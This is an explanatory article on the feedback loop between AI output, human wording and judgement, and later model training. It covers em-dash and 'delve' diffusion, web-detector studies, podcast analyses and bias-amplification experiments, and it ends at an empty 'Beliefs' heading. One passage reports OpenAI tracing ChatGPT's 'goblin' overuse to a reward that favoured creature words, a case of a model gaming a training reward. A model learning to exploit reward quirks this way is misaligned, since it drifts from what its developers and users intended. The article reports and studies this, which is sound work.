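# The feedback loop between AI output, human thinking and what people ask AI for

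## What is the loop, and what are its parts?

The feedback loop between AI and people runs from AI output to human thinking, to what people ask AI for, and back to later AI output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from text that people produced, and developers then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Reading what the models write can change how people speak and judge, and what they believe. People whose thinking has changed may ask AI for different things, prefer different answers and publish different text, and developers use some of that material to train later models.

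The idea is older than chatbots. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of models that change the data developers later use to retrain them. In their example, a bank rates a borrower as risky and so charges more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the model's influence on the data is small enough. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) broadened the subject to people and learning algorithms that continually change each other.

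The em dash, the long dash that sets off a phrase, is an example of how the loop can work. Most people outside professional writing seldom type it, partly because standard keyboards have no key for it, but a language model can produce one as easily as a comma. Some models use it unusually often. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that training on text full of headings and lists gives models a tendency towards structure, which shows up as dashes when they have to write plain prose. People then saw the dash in chatbot answers and in each other's documents. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found that the share of clinical preprints (papers posted before peer review) using it in their discussion sections roughly tripled after chatbots arrived, reaching almost one in five in 2025. Readers began to take the dash for a sign of AI writing, though *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), a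 study of US congressional press releases, treats that association as anecdotal until someone measures it. Some of these readers asked ChatGPT to stop using the dash. In November 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that the chatbot would finally comply if users put the request in their standing instructions, but Gizmodo pointed out that its default habit had not changed.

The dash fed back to developers in two opposing ways. Complaints put pressure on OpenAI to curb it, while thousands of published papers added to the text from which the next model could learn it. Nobody has followed one reader through this whole process, so the case rests on a chain of separate observations, as does most of the evidence on the loop.

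The circle has four links:

1. AI output reaches people, in a chat window or in articles, emails and posts that someone wrote with AI help.
2. What people see changes how they think, which here includes how they speak, what they judge to be true or good, and how sure they are.
3. Changed thinking changes requests, both the subjects people bring to an AI system and the words in which they ask.
4. Requests, ratings and published text go into later models.

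The loop can also skip human thinking. If a doctor pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a preprint, its dashes can reach the next model's training data. For this reason, a rise in AI-sounding text on the web is weak evidence about human thinking, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* treats the dash as a marker for a whole population of papers, never as proof about one of them.

### How people's words get into a model

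Developers build a language model in stages, and two of them matter for the loop. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A model trained on text learns to predict each word from the words before it. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) describes the ideal case, in which a model that did this perfectly would reproduce the proportions in its training text. If one in fifty sentences in that text had an em dash, so would one in fifty of the sentences the model wrote. Pre-training therefore leaves a habit about as common as it was in the training text.

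In preference learning, which comes afterwards, people rate answers or choose between them, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answers people liked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers also reward models for correct answers in mathematics and code, where taste matters much less. After release, they often collect feedback from users and keep adjusting the model, so ratings can change it without a new round of pre-training.

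OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how training by reward can make a habit much stronger. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. It traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two thirds of its uses of "goblin". The word then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the data for a later round of training. This feedback loop ran inside the company, from output to reward to training data and back to output. Users and employees noticed the creature words and complained, but OpenAI did not examine whether anyone outside the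 company began to think or talk more about goblins.

### Three time scales

Within one conversation, the loop takes minutes and involves no training. The model takes the growing conversation as input for each new reply, and the user asks each new question in light of the last answer. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, illustrates this with invented figures for two models that each help 100 people draft a routine email. People who get a merely usable draft return with another routine job, those who get an excellent one try something delicate, and those who get an unusable one leave. In the second round, the weaker model receives 80 routine and 10 difficult requests, while the stronger model receives 10 routine and 80 difficult ones. The stronger model ends with a lower overall success rate, 81% against 87%, because its users attempted harder things.

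Over months, the user's habits change. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people and found that users mostly settled into a way of asking within a handful of sessions. Wording from those first sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often later on. People who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started experimenting again. The records cannot establish causes, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, but they are evidence against the idea that users adapt steadily to every reply.

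The slowest scale is that of successive model versions, and it is the only one where training completes the loop. Developers mostly pool what they learn from all users, so a habit that some users reward can reach people who never asked for it. Corrections also arrive late. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found out why earlier models kept mentioning goblins, and when the new model did the same in the company's coding tool, OpenAI had to restrain it with a written instruction.

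A result on one scale does not carry over to another. An answer that sways someone for ten minutes may not change their habits, and a habit shared by a few thousand people may be too rare to be noticeable in a training set.

### Loop gain

Whether a loop matters in the long run depends on its gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies a small change. Suppose a model starts using a phrase 10 more times per million words than people ordinarily would. With a gain of 0.5, the excess falls to 5 after one trip, then 2.5, then 1.25, and is soon too small to detect. With a gain of 1.2, it grows to 12, then 14.4, then 17.3.

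| Loop gain | Start | After 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 3 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 |
| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| −1.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 |

A loop with a gain below 1 can still amplify a push that recurs every round. The table shows the effect of a single nudge, but some pressures do recur, such as a reward that favours a certain word each time developers train. In the simplest version of Hardt's model, each round's result equals a fixed outside push plus the gain times the previous result, and the result settles at the push divided by one minus the gain. A steady push of 10 therefore settles at 20 with a gain of 0.5 and at 100 with a gain of 0.9.

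The loop's gain is the product of what each link passes on, so a shift can grow only if at least one link amplifies it. Li's model of a conversation has two such factors, the sensitivity of the user's next prompt to the AI's reply and the sensitivity of the reply to the prompt, and the behaviour changes where their product crosses 1. If the four links here passed on 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 of a shift (made-up numbers), the gain would be only 0.18, even though each link passed on at least half.

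Training on text alone does not seem to produce a gain above 1. In Hardt's idealised case, a share of the new training text comes from the current model and the rest is fresh human writing. Each new version keeps exactly that share of the previous version's distance from human usage. The gain therefore equals the machine-written share, so it is 0.5 when half the text is machine-written and cannot exceed 1. But this result assumes that human usage stays fixed. If people have begun to write like the model, human usage is changing too, and that possibility is the reason to study the human links in the loop.

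Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, give an example of amplification. They asked 50 people whether arrays of faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on those answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants, who had no overall lean at first, then saw the classifier's verdicts while they judged. Their own first answers moved to 56% sad on average and 61% in the final block, which is 6 and 11 points above an even split, compared with 3 points for the original group.

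Most of the increase in the classifier's bias came from noise in the labels. Trained on accurate labels with a 3-point lean toward "sad", the classifier reproduced the 3 points, but with random labels that had the same lean, it answered "sad" every time. The experiment covered only one pass through the loop, so it doesn't establish a gain of between 2 and 4. Nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's answers, and the participants couldn't choose what to ask it.

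A gain above 1 cannot last forever, because a phrase can't take up more than all of the text. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, note that this kind of saturation can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without limit.

People can also push back, which makes the gain negative, so a shift one way in the AI's output produces a shift the other way. Hardt's everyday example is a traffic forecast that sends so many drivers down a quiet road that the road jams. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports a possible example in language. In social media writing, a measure based on how predictable text is to language models rose 23% towards AI patterns in early 2023, then fell 18% from its peak by 2024, which works out to almost its starting level. The paper interprets the reversal as writers avoiding a style that had become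 embarrassing. That is plausible, though newer models that write differently might produce a similar pattern.

People can push back only against what they notice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants who edited AI drafts to match their own style did not often remove the words associated with AI. People's beliefs also shift in different directions. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) needed separate categories for users who reversed their view to agree with the AI and users who moved against it. Pagan and colleagues stress that a negative gain does not guarantee stability. The swings die out at a gain of −0.5, but at −1.2 each overcorrection is larger than the last.

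### The comparison with recommender systems

Social media feeds and online shops have run a loop of this kind for years. Users' choices become the data that trains the recommender, whose suggestions influence the next choices, as *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes. A recommender picks from items that already exist, while a language model writes new ones and can give a reader a phrase or an argument that nobody had published. Users also contribute more to a language model, because they write requests in free text, while a feed mostly gets clicks. Recommenders tailor their choices to each person, but language models have mostly learned from all users together, as *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) points out. This makes a shared drift a more natural worry with language models than a private bubble. Systematic reviews have not reached a firm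 conclusion on whether recommenders create echo chambers, even after many experiments and simulations, which is a reason to be patient with similar questions about language models.

### One link is not the circle

Most research tests only one link in the loop. Qiu and colleagues, who hypothesise that the loop could entrench false beliefs, complain that earlier studies looked mainly at AI's influence on people and left out people's influence on AI. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how words that chatbots favour, such as "delve", have spread into everyday speech. This is evidence that people pick up words from machines, but it does not show that they ask for different things as a result, or that later models say "delve" more. If developers filter the word out, the loop is broken at that point, however many people use it. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*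 (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models people and language models as one coupled system and finds three possible regimes: improvement in both, a fragile balance, and decline. Which one applies depends on how strong the links are, and that has to be measured.

Even good evidence for several links in the loop doesn't establish their combined effect. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) drew on an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats tended to choose different chatbots. Their own tests showed that feedback simulated from survey data on the two groups makes identical models diverge. For the models to keep diverging, users would also have to notice the new differences and choose accordingly in each round. A one-shot experiment can't observe that, so they simulated this part.

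## How much of what people read now comes from AI?

The first of the loop's four links, from AI output to readers, is the easiest to measure. People read AI text on ordinary web pages, in the summaries that search engines place above their results, and in chatbots. Researchers can use surveys to count chatbot users, but to measure AI text on the web they have to work out which pages came from a model, usually without labels.

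### AI text on the web

Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a US polling and research organisation, tested 490,000 English-language web pages for signs of AI writing (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). They drew 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The snapshots came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web that AI developers also use as training text. The researchers used Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or substantial AI editing. In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

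Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used a different method and also estimated that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They sampled pages from August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which saves copies of websites. They took the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each page and discarded anything under 100 words or not in English. They based the estimate on Pangram v3, a commercial detector, which classed almost none of the new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted before ChatGPT.

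The 10% and 35% figures don't conflict, because the 10% covers the whole web and the 35% covers only recent additions to it. Pages from before ChatGPT's release can't contain chatbot text unless someone has since rewritten them. If 35% of pages from after the release contain AI text and older pages contain none, an overall share of 10% implies that the newer pages make up about 29% of the web (0.29 × 0.35 ≈ 0.10). This calculation assumes that pages with a publication date are typical. They may not be, since only 10% to 15% of pages carried one, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The two 35% figures also match partly by chance, because Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers new websites in mid-2025, while Pew's covers all pages dated from late 2022 to July 2026.

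*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. For English pages alone, the figure was 33%, more than three times Pew's. Part of the gap comes from what counts as a page. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. They also corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. They calculated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without the text extraction. That is still above Pew's 10%, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

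Both studies found far more AI text on commercial sites than on university and government ones:

| Web domain | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2021 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's 2026 sample included only 669 .gov pages, so 0.8% is about five pages, too few to establish a trend. Visokay and colleagues had a larger sample and found growth on government sites, but only about 4 percentage points since late 2021, compared with 27 on .com sites.

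Growth has also sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since, by Visokay and colleagues' estimate. The overall share can keep rising even if AI's share of new pages levels off, because new pages with a lot of AI text keep joining old ones with almost none.

### What detectors get wrong

A detector makes two kinds of error: it flags human writing (a false alarm) and it passes AI writing as human (a miss). If both rates are known, a simple formula corrects the result:

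true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, raises a false alarm on 1% of human pages and catches 72% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1), or about 13%. With a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, the true share would be only 8%. Visokay and colleagues made the same kind of correction with a more elaborate statistical model.

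Those rates are realistic. Pages from before ChatGPT are a good test for false alarms, since nearly every flag on them must be wrong. Pew's set-up flagged about 1% of such pages. In Visokay and colleagues' study, the same detector with a different cut-off and text preparation flagged 4.5% of early English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Misses are harder to measure because doing so requires text known to come from AI. The detector caught 72% of AI text on one standard English test set, but only 36% on a set of other languages. Much of the text in those sets came from models of around 2023, so nobody knows how well the rates hold for current models.

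Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because most of the pages were human-written, the detectors would still have agreed on roughly 90% if each had assigned the same number of flags at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A bigger weakness is that all three web studies depend mainly on detectors from one company, Pangram, so any blind spot those detectors share would affect all three studies. Visokay and colleagues added an unrelated detector, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, but on real web pages it did little better than chance. To reach their estimate of 24%, they also assumed that the detectors' error rates changed only once, when chatbots arrived. In a pilot where the false-alarm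 rate could drift freely, the estimate fell between 9% and 22%. The rise since 2022 is much too large to be explained by detector error, but its exact size is uncertain.

Detectors are still unreliable on a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case.

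### What the new text is like

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. For each belief, they calculated a measure for every monthly sample and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's share of AI text. They then asked 853 US adults whether they held these beliefs. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which the measure rises with the share of AI text, and the p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

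| Belief | Measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| False information is more frequent | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Writing is more sanitised and cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
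| Articles link less to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
| Texts are longer but contain less | How far the text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Three-letter sequences that pairs of pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

(The 75% is doubtful, because the paper's figures for agreeing, neutral and disagreeing answers on that question add up to 110%.)

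Only the narrowing of meaning and the more positive tone were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and both would also meet the stricter threshold of 0.008 that suits a set of six tests. Individual pages showed the same pattern. AI pages had an average similarity to each other of 0.070, about a third higher than the 0.053 for human pages. Both numbers are close to zero on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, so two random pages have little in common whoever wrote them. The difference in tone was much larger, with an average positive score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest.

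Neither result shows that AI caused the change. The AI share rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose would correlate with it. The type of site could also explain some of the difference, because product pages are cheerful whoever writes them. If shops use AI more than other sites do, AI pages will look more cheerful and more alike even if the model adds nothing. Comparing human and AI pages of the same type would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of site type.

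The four negative results are weak evidence that nothing happened. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant, so the test would miss a modest effect. The check on false information was especially weak. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out up to five checkable claims per page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. That covers roughly 250 websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, which is seven or eight per month. The check also counted only claims that someone could refute. Dolezal told 404 Media, a technology news site, that AI might still be adding claims that nobody can check.

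The measure of style was crude as well, since shared three-letter sequences reflect little of a writer's voice. Word counts do show a change. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that a set of words AI models favour, including "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in 2026. Em dashes stayed at about four to six per 10,000 words until early 2025, then rose to 11, or roughly one every 900 words. Most of that rise came after Dolezal and colleagues' last sample.

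### Pages published and pages read

Counting pages gives a page that nobody opens the same weight as one with a million readers. None of the three studies had data on visits, but Visokay and colleagues came closer to measuring readership by grouping websites by how many other sites link to them and how well linked those sites are. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most-linked group, which includes Yahoo, Harvard and the Financial Times, and on 27.5% in the least-linked group. The two least-linked groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for about four fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021.

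Someone who followed links at random would therefore see less AI text than the page count suggests. Weighting the groups by how likely such a person is to land on them lowers the 24% to between 16% and 21%. Real readers instead arrive through search engines, social media and habit, and may spend most of their time on a handful of sites. Newspapers are one indication of what they find there. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American papers in summer 2025, about 9% of which showed AI use, mostly in small local outlets.

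Common Crawl also leaves out much of what people read, because it can't reach pages behind a login or inside an app. That excludes most large social media platforms, as well as private emails and messages that people now draft or polish with AI. The web studies therefore don't measure how much of an ordinary person's daily reading comes from AI, which could be higher or lower than AI's share of web pages.

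### Chatbots and search summaries

In a chatbot, there is no need for a detector. An OpenAI executive, Adam Fry, put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month, but 

 journalists, writing for the Polish broadcaster in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, caution that weekly and monthly counts are not comparable. The totals also can't be added together, because many people use more than one chatbot.

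Surveys avoid that double counting. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 72% of adults under 30 said they read them.

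Since 60% of adults read AI summaries and only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot. That is more than a fifth of adults who don't use chatbots, and the share is higher if any chatbot users don't read the summaries.

Browsing records show the same pattern without relying on people's memory. In March 2025, Pew tracked the web use of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. That month, 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, while 13% visited an AI tool such as ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online*. Website visits can miss people who use a chatbot only through its app, so the true gap may be smaller. When a summary appeared, people were less likely to click through to other websites, and they very rarely opened the sources it cited, Library Learning Space reports. For some searches,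 the AI summary was probably all they read on the subject.

AI text is getting harder to avoid. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that the company was merging its AI summaries, its chatbot-style AI Mode and traditional search into one experience, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can still read text that AI wrote or edited above their search results, on a local firm's website and in a colleague's email. Because non-users also read some AI text, comparing them with chatbot users will tend to understate any effect that AI text has on how people think.

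## Does AI output change how people speak and judge?

People who don't use chatbots also read AI text, so researchers can compare words instead of comparing chatbot users with non-users. If AI output affects how people talk, the words that models overuse should have become more common after ChatGPT's release, while the use of other words continued as before.

AI output could change people's wording, judgements or beliefs. Someone who picks up "meticulous" from a chatbot may think exactly as they did before. A change in judgement affects how people assess what they perceive, such as whether a face looks sad. A change in belief affects what they hold to be true or right, or how sure they are of it. Only the evidence on wording extends far outside the laboratory.

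### Words that spread into speech

Unscripted speech is a better test of AI's influence on people than writing, which a chatbot may have produced. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, first examined academic talks, which are often scripted. For the 2026 version of the study, they started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published since 2017. They kept an episode only if a ten-minute slice from the middle had at least two speakers taking turns and a classifier labeled the audio as unscripted. To train the classifier, they used three people's ratings of 399 episodes for fillers, repetitions and hesitations, which are common in spontaneous talk but rare in reading aloud. The classifier was about 90% accurate on held-out episodes. This left 824,634 episodes with 737,083 hours of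 audio.

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had OpenAI's models polish thousands of scientific abstracts and compared the results with the originals. "Delve" came top. In one set of abstracts, the odds of finding the word were about 380 times higher after editing by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

A rise in "delve" after November 2022 would prove little by itself, since word use drifts all the time. The researchers needed to estimate how often podcasters would have said it if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a synthetic control, a method that Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller applied in 2010 to California's tobacco control programme, with a weighted mix of other states standing in for a California without the programme. For "delve", the stand-in is a mix of other words:

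1. Count the share of each month's episodes that contain "delve".
2. List possible donor words. Leave out the 20 closest to "delve" in meaning, because people who switch from "explore" to "delve" would push "explore" down and exaggerate the gap. Leave out words that ChatGPT uses unusually often or seldom.
3. Keep the 100 donors whose use in the six years before ChatGPT was most like that of "delve".
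4. Give each donor a weight of zero or more, with a total of 1, so that the mix follows "delve" as closely as possible over those six years.
5. Carry the same mix forward past the release. The gap between the mix and the real figures is the estimated effect.

In science and technology podcasts, the mix was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and the rest six other words. These words have only a similar history in common. From December 2023 to May 2024, "delve" appeared in more episodes than the mix predicted, by an average of 44% (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). In a hypothetical month when the mix predicted "delve" in 2% of episodes, a 44% gap would mean the word appeared in 2.88%.

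To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 donor words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word. After the release, none diverged from its control as much as "delve" did, relative to how well the control had fitted before. The p-value is therefore 1 in 101, or about 0.01. By late 2025, however, the rise in "delve" had disappeared.

| Podcasts | "Delve" against its control, December 2023 to May 2024 | p-value | November 2025 to April 2026 | p-value |
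|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | 0.01 | −15% | 0.25 |
| Education | +32% | 0.06 | −11% | 0.49 |
| Business | +31% | 0.04 | −30% | 0.07 |
| Sport | −7% | 0.66 | −38% | 0.21 |
| Sample across categories | +9% | 0.22 | −35% | 0.05 |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, where speakers had probably seen the most AI text. A donor word can distort the control if its use changes for reasons unrelated to AI. "Dose", for instance, may have risen and fallen with news about vaccines, and a fall after 2022 would make the gap for "delve" look too big. But the result held up reasonably well with other ways of choosing and weighting donors, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.09. The rate of "delve" per word spoken, with no control, also rose by about half.

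Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 grew faster in use than their controls after its release (13 clearly) and 8 grew more slowly (2 clearly). On average, the 36 words gained about 7% a year on their controls. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, the average gain was close to zero. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls.

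*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), a smaller study that was more cautious about the cause, compared word use before and after 2022 in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6 less common, and the average increase was statistically significant. Among their synonyms, 42 became more common and 45 less common. Use of "delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but there were only about 31 uses before and 50 after, too few to rule out chance.

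Anderson and colleagues left open whether AI had caused the change or whether the language was shifting anyway. A before-and-after comparison can't settle this, because a word may already have been rising. Topics also changed. "Align", one of the five words with a significant increase, is the usual term for making AI systems do what people want, a subject technology podcasts may have discussed more after ChatGPT. "Crucial" became 25% less common in their podcasts, although it rose relative to its control in the larger study. Both results can be true if the control fell further, so the result depends heavily on the comparison used. The test with 28 false dates makes an existing trend a less likely explanation, so AI is the best available explanation for the overall pattern, though not for every word.

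### A randomised test

Podcasts don't show whether a speaker picked up a word from a chatbot, an AI-written article or another podcaster. In an April 2026 experiment to test direct contact, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people each play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup" and "repair" or "fix", with the set of words chosen at random. In each of 12 rounds, participants worked out which of six pictures the chatbot had in view, then described that picture aloud.

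Participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. About four fifths of the gap remained. When they then had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

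The words people encountered were chosen at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people also copy each other's words, and the effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between humans. AI differs mainly in scale, since one model can spread the same word preferences to millions of people. The test also made it easy to copy the chatbot's words. "Mug" is no stranger a word than "cup", and participants were describing the new pictures for a future player of the same game, so some may have treated "mug" as the game's own term.

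### Why "delve" fell back

OpenAI's newer models began using "delve" less at about the same time as the public learned to see the word as a sign of AI writing. In edited abstracts, the odds ratio for "delve" fell from 380 with GPT-3.5 to 100 with GPT-4 Turbo, 40 with GPT-4o and 0.7 with GPT-5, which means that editing with GPT-5 made the word rarer. Han (2026) points out in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that the podcast data can't isolate the effect of either change because the two overlapped.

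If speakers mainly followed the models, the correction came from OpenAI, and the next overused word could spread just as far before a developer steps in. If they mainly chose to avoid the word, people can resist the feedback loop without help from developers.

Some evidence suggests that people have started avoiding "delve". In the sample across categories, its use fell 35% below its control, whereas it would have returned to roughly its earlier level if people had only stopped picking it up from chatbots. GPT-5 also tends not to use the word, but this is a weak explanation for the fall, because Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that early ChatGPT models tended not to use. The size of the fall is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −57% to −7%. The drop in science and technology could also be chance, and by then the control's predictions extended more than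 three years beyond the period it was built on.

GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's signature words, yet podcasters still say "boast" and "meticulous" more than their controls predict. Neither word became as notorious as "delve". Han describes three possible fates for a word that models overuse: it becomes normal, its use rises and then falls once people associate it with AI, or it never catches on. "Delve" seems to have risen and then fallen in science podcasts, but it never caught on in sports podcasts. "Meticulous" may be becoming normal. Han proposes comparing words that models overuse equally but that differ in how widely people recognise them as AI words. If people are avoiding words because they associate them with AI, only the widely recognised ones should decline.

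Avoidance of this kind works only on words that people notice, and almost nobody in the experiment noticed the chatbot's.

### Judgements

Han warns that similar wording doesn't prove similar thinking, so judgement has to be tested separately. Glickman and Sharot did this in a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. In one experiment, people judging whether faces looked sad or happy had a 3-point bias towards "sad". A classifier trained on their answers had a 15-point bias, and new participants then picked up part of it.

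Each array showed 12 faces for half a second. The new participants first judged 150 arrays alone. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Their first answers also shifted, from 51% "sad" in the first 50 trials to 61% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that array, so they couldn't have been copying it and must have learned its lean toward "sad".

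The researchers then replaced the AI with people. A group of 50 studied the original participants' answers and then called 55% of new arrays sad, not significantly different from the original 53%. Another group saw these 50 people's answers instead of the AI's and developed no bias. Of two further groups, one saw AI answers labeled as a person's, and the other saw human answers labeled as an AI's.

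| Source of the answers | Label participants saw | Changed their answer when it disagreed | "Sad" first answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 55% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 55% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant rise |

The label had its largest effect on whether people deferred to an answer on a single array. When they believed an AI had produced the answer, they deferred about twice as often if it did come from an AI, and almost three times as often if it came from a human. People developed the largest lasting bias over the session when the answers were strongly biased and they knew an AI had produced them. Participants had some reason to trust the algorithm, since the researchers had told them it was trained for the task. Glickman and Sharot note that it can be perfectly rational to learn from a source you believe is better than you,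 even if it turns out to be biased.

The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one was always right, one guessed about 25 points too high on average, and one was erratic but not biased in either direction. Here too, participants answered before they saw the algorithm's estimate. After 30 trials with the biased algorithm, people's own overestimate had grown from 0.6 to 2.7 points. With the accurate one, their average error shrank from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Longer sessions with a single algorithm had larger effects, with an average bias of 5 points in the group that used the biased algorithm and an average improvement of 3.6 points in the group that used the accurate one.

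Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had moved them equally relative to their starting point. People who underestimate a biased algorithm's influence are less likely to guard against it.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed White men. One hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at sets of these pictures for a second and a half each, and then chose again. They picked White men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

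None of these systems was a chatbot, and in two of the three tasks people judged things they rarely have to judge, such as dots and briefly shown faces. An AI's bias may influence people less when they have their own experience to go on. The experiments do show that people can pick up a machine's error as a habit, and that whether the machine's influence helps or harms them depends on the quality of its answers.

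### Beliefs

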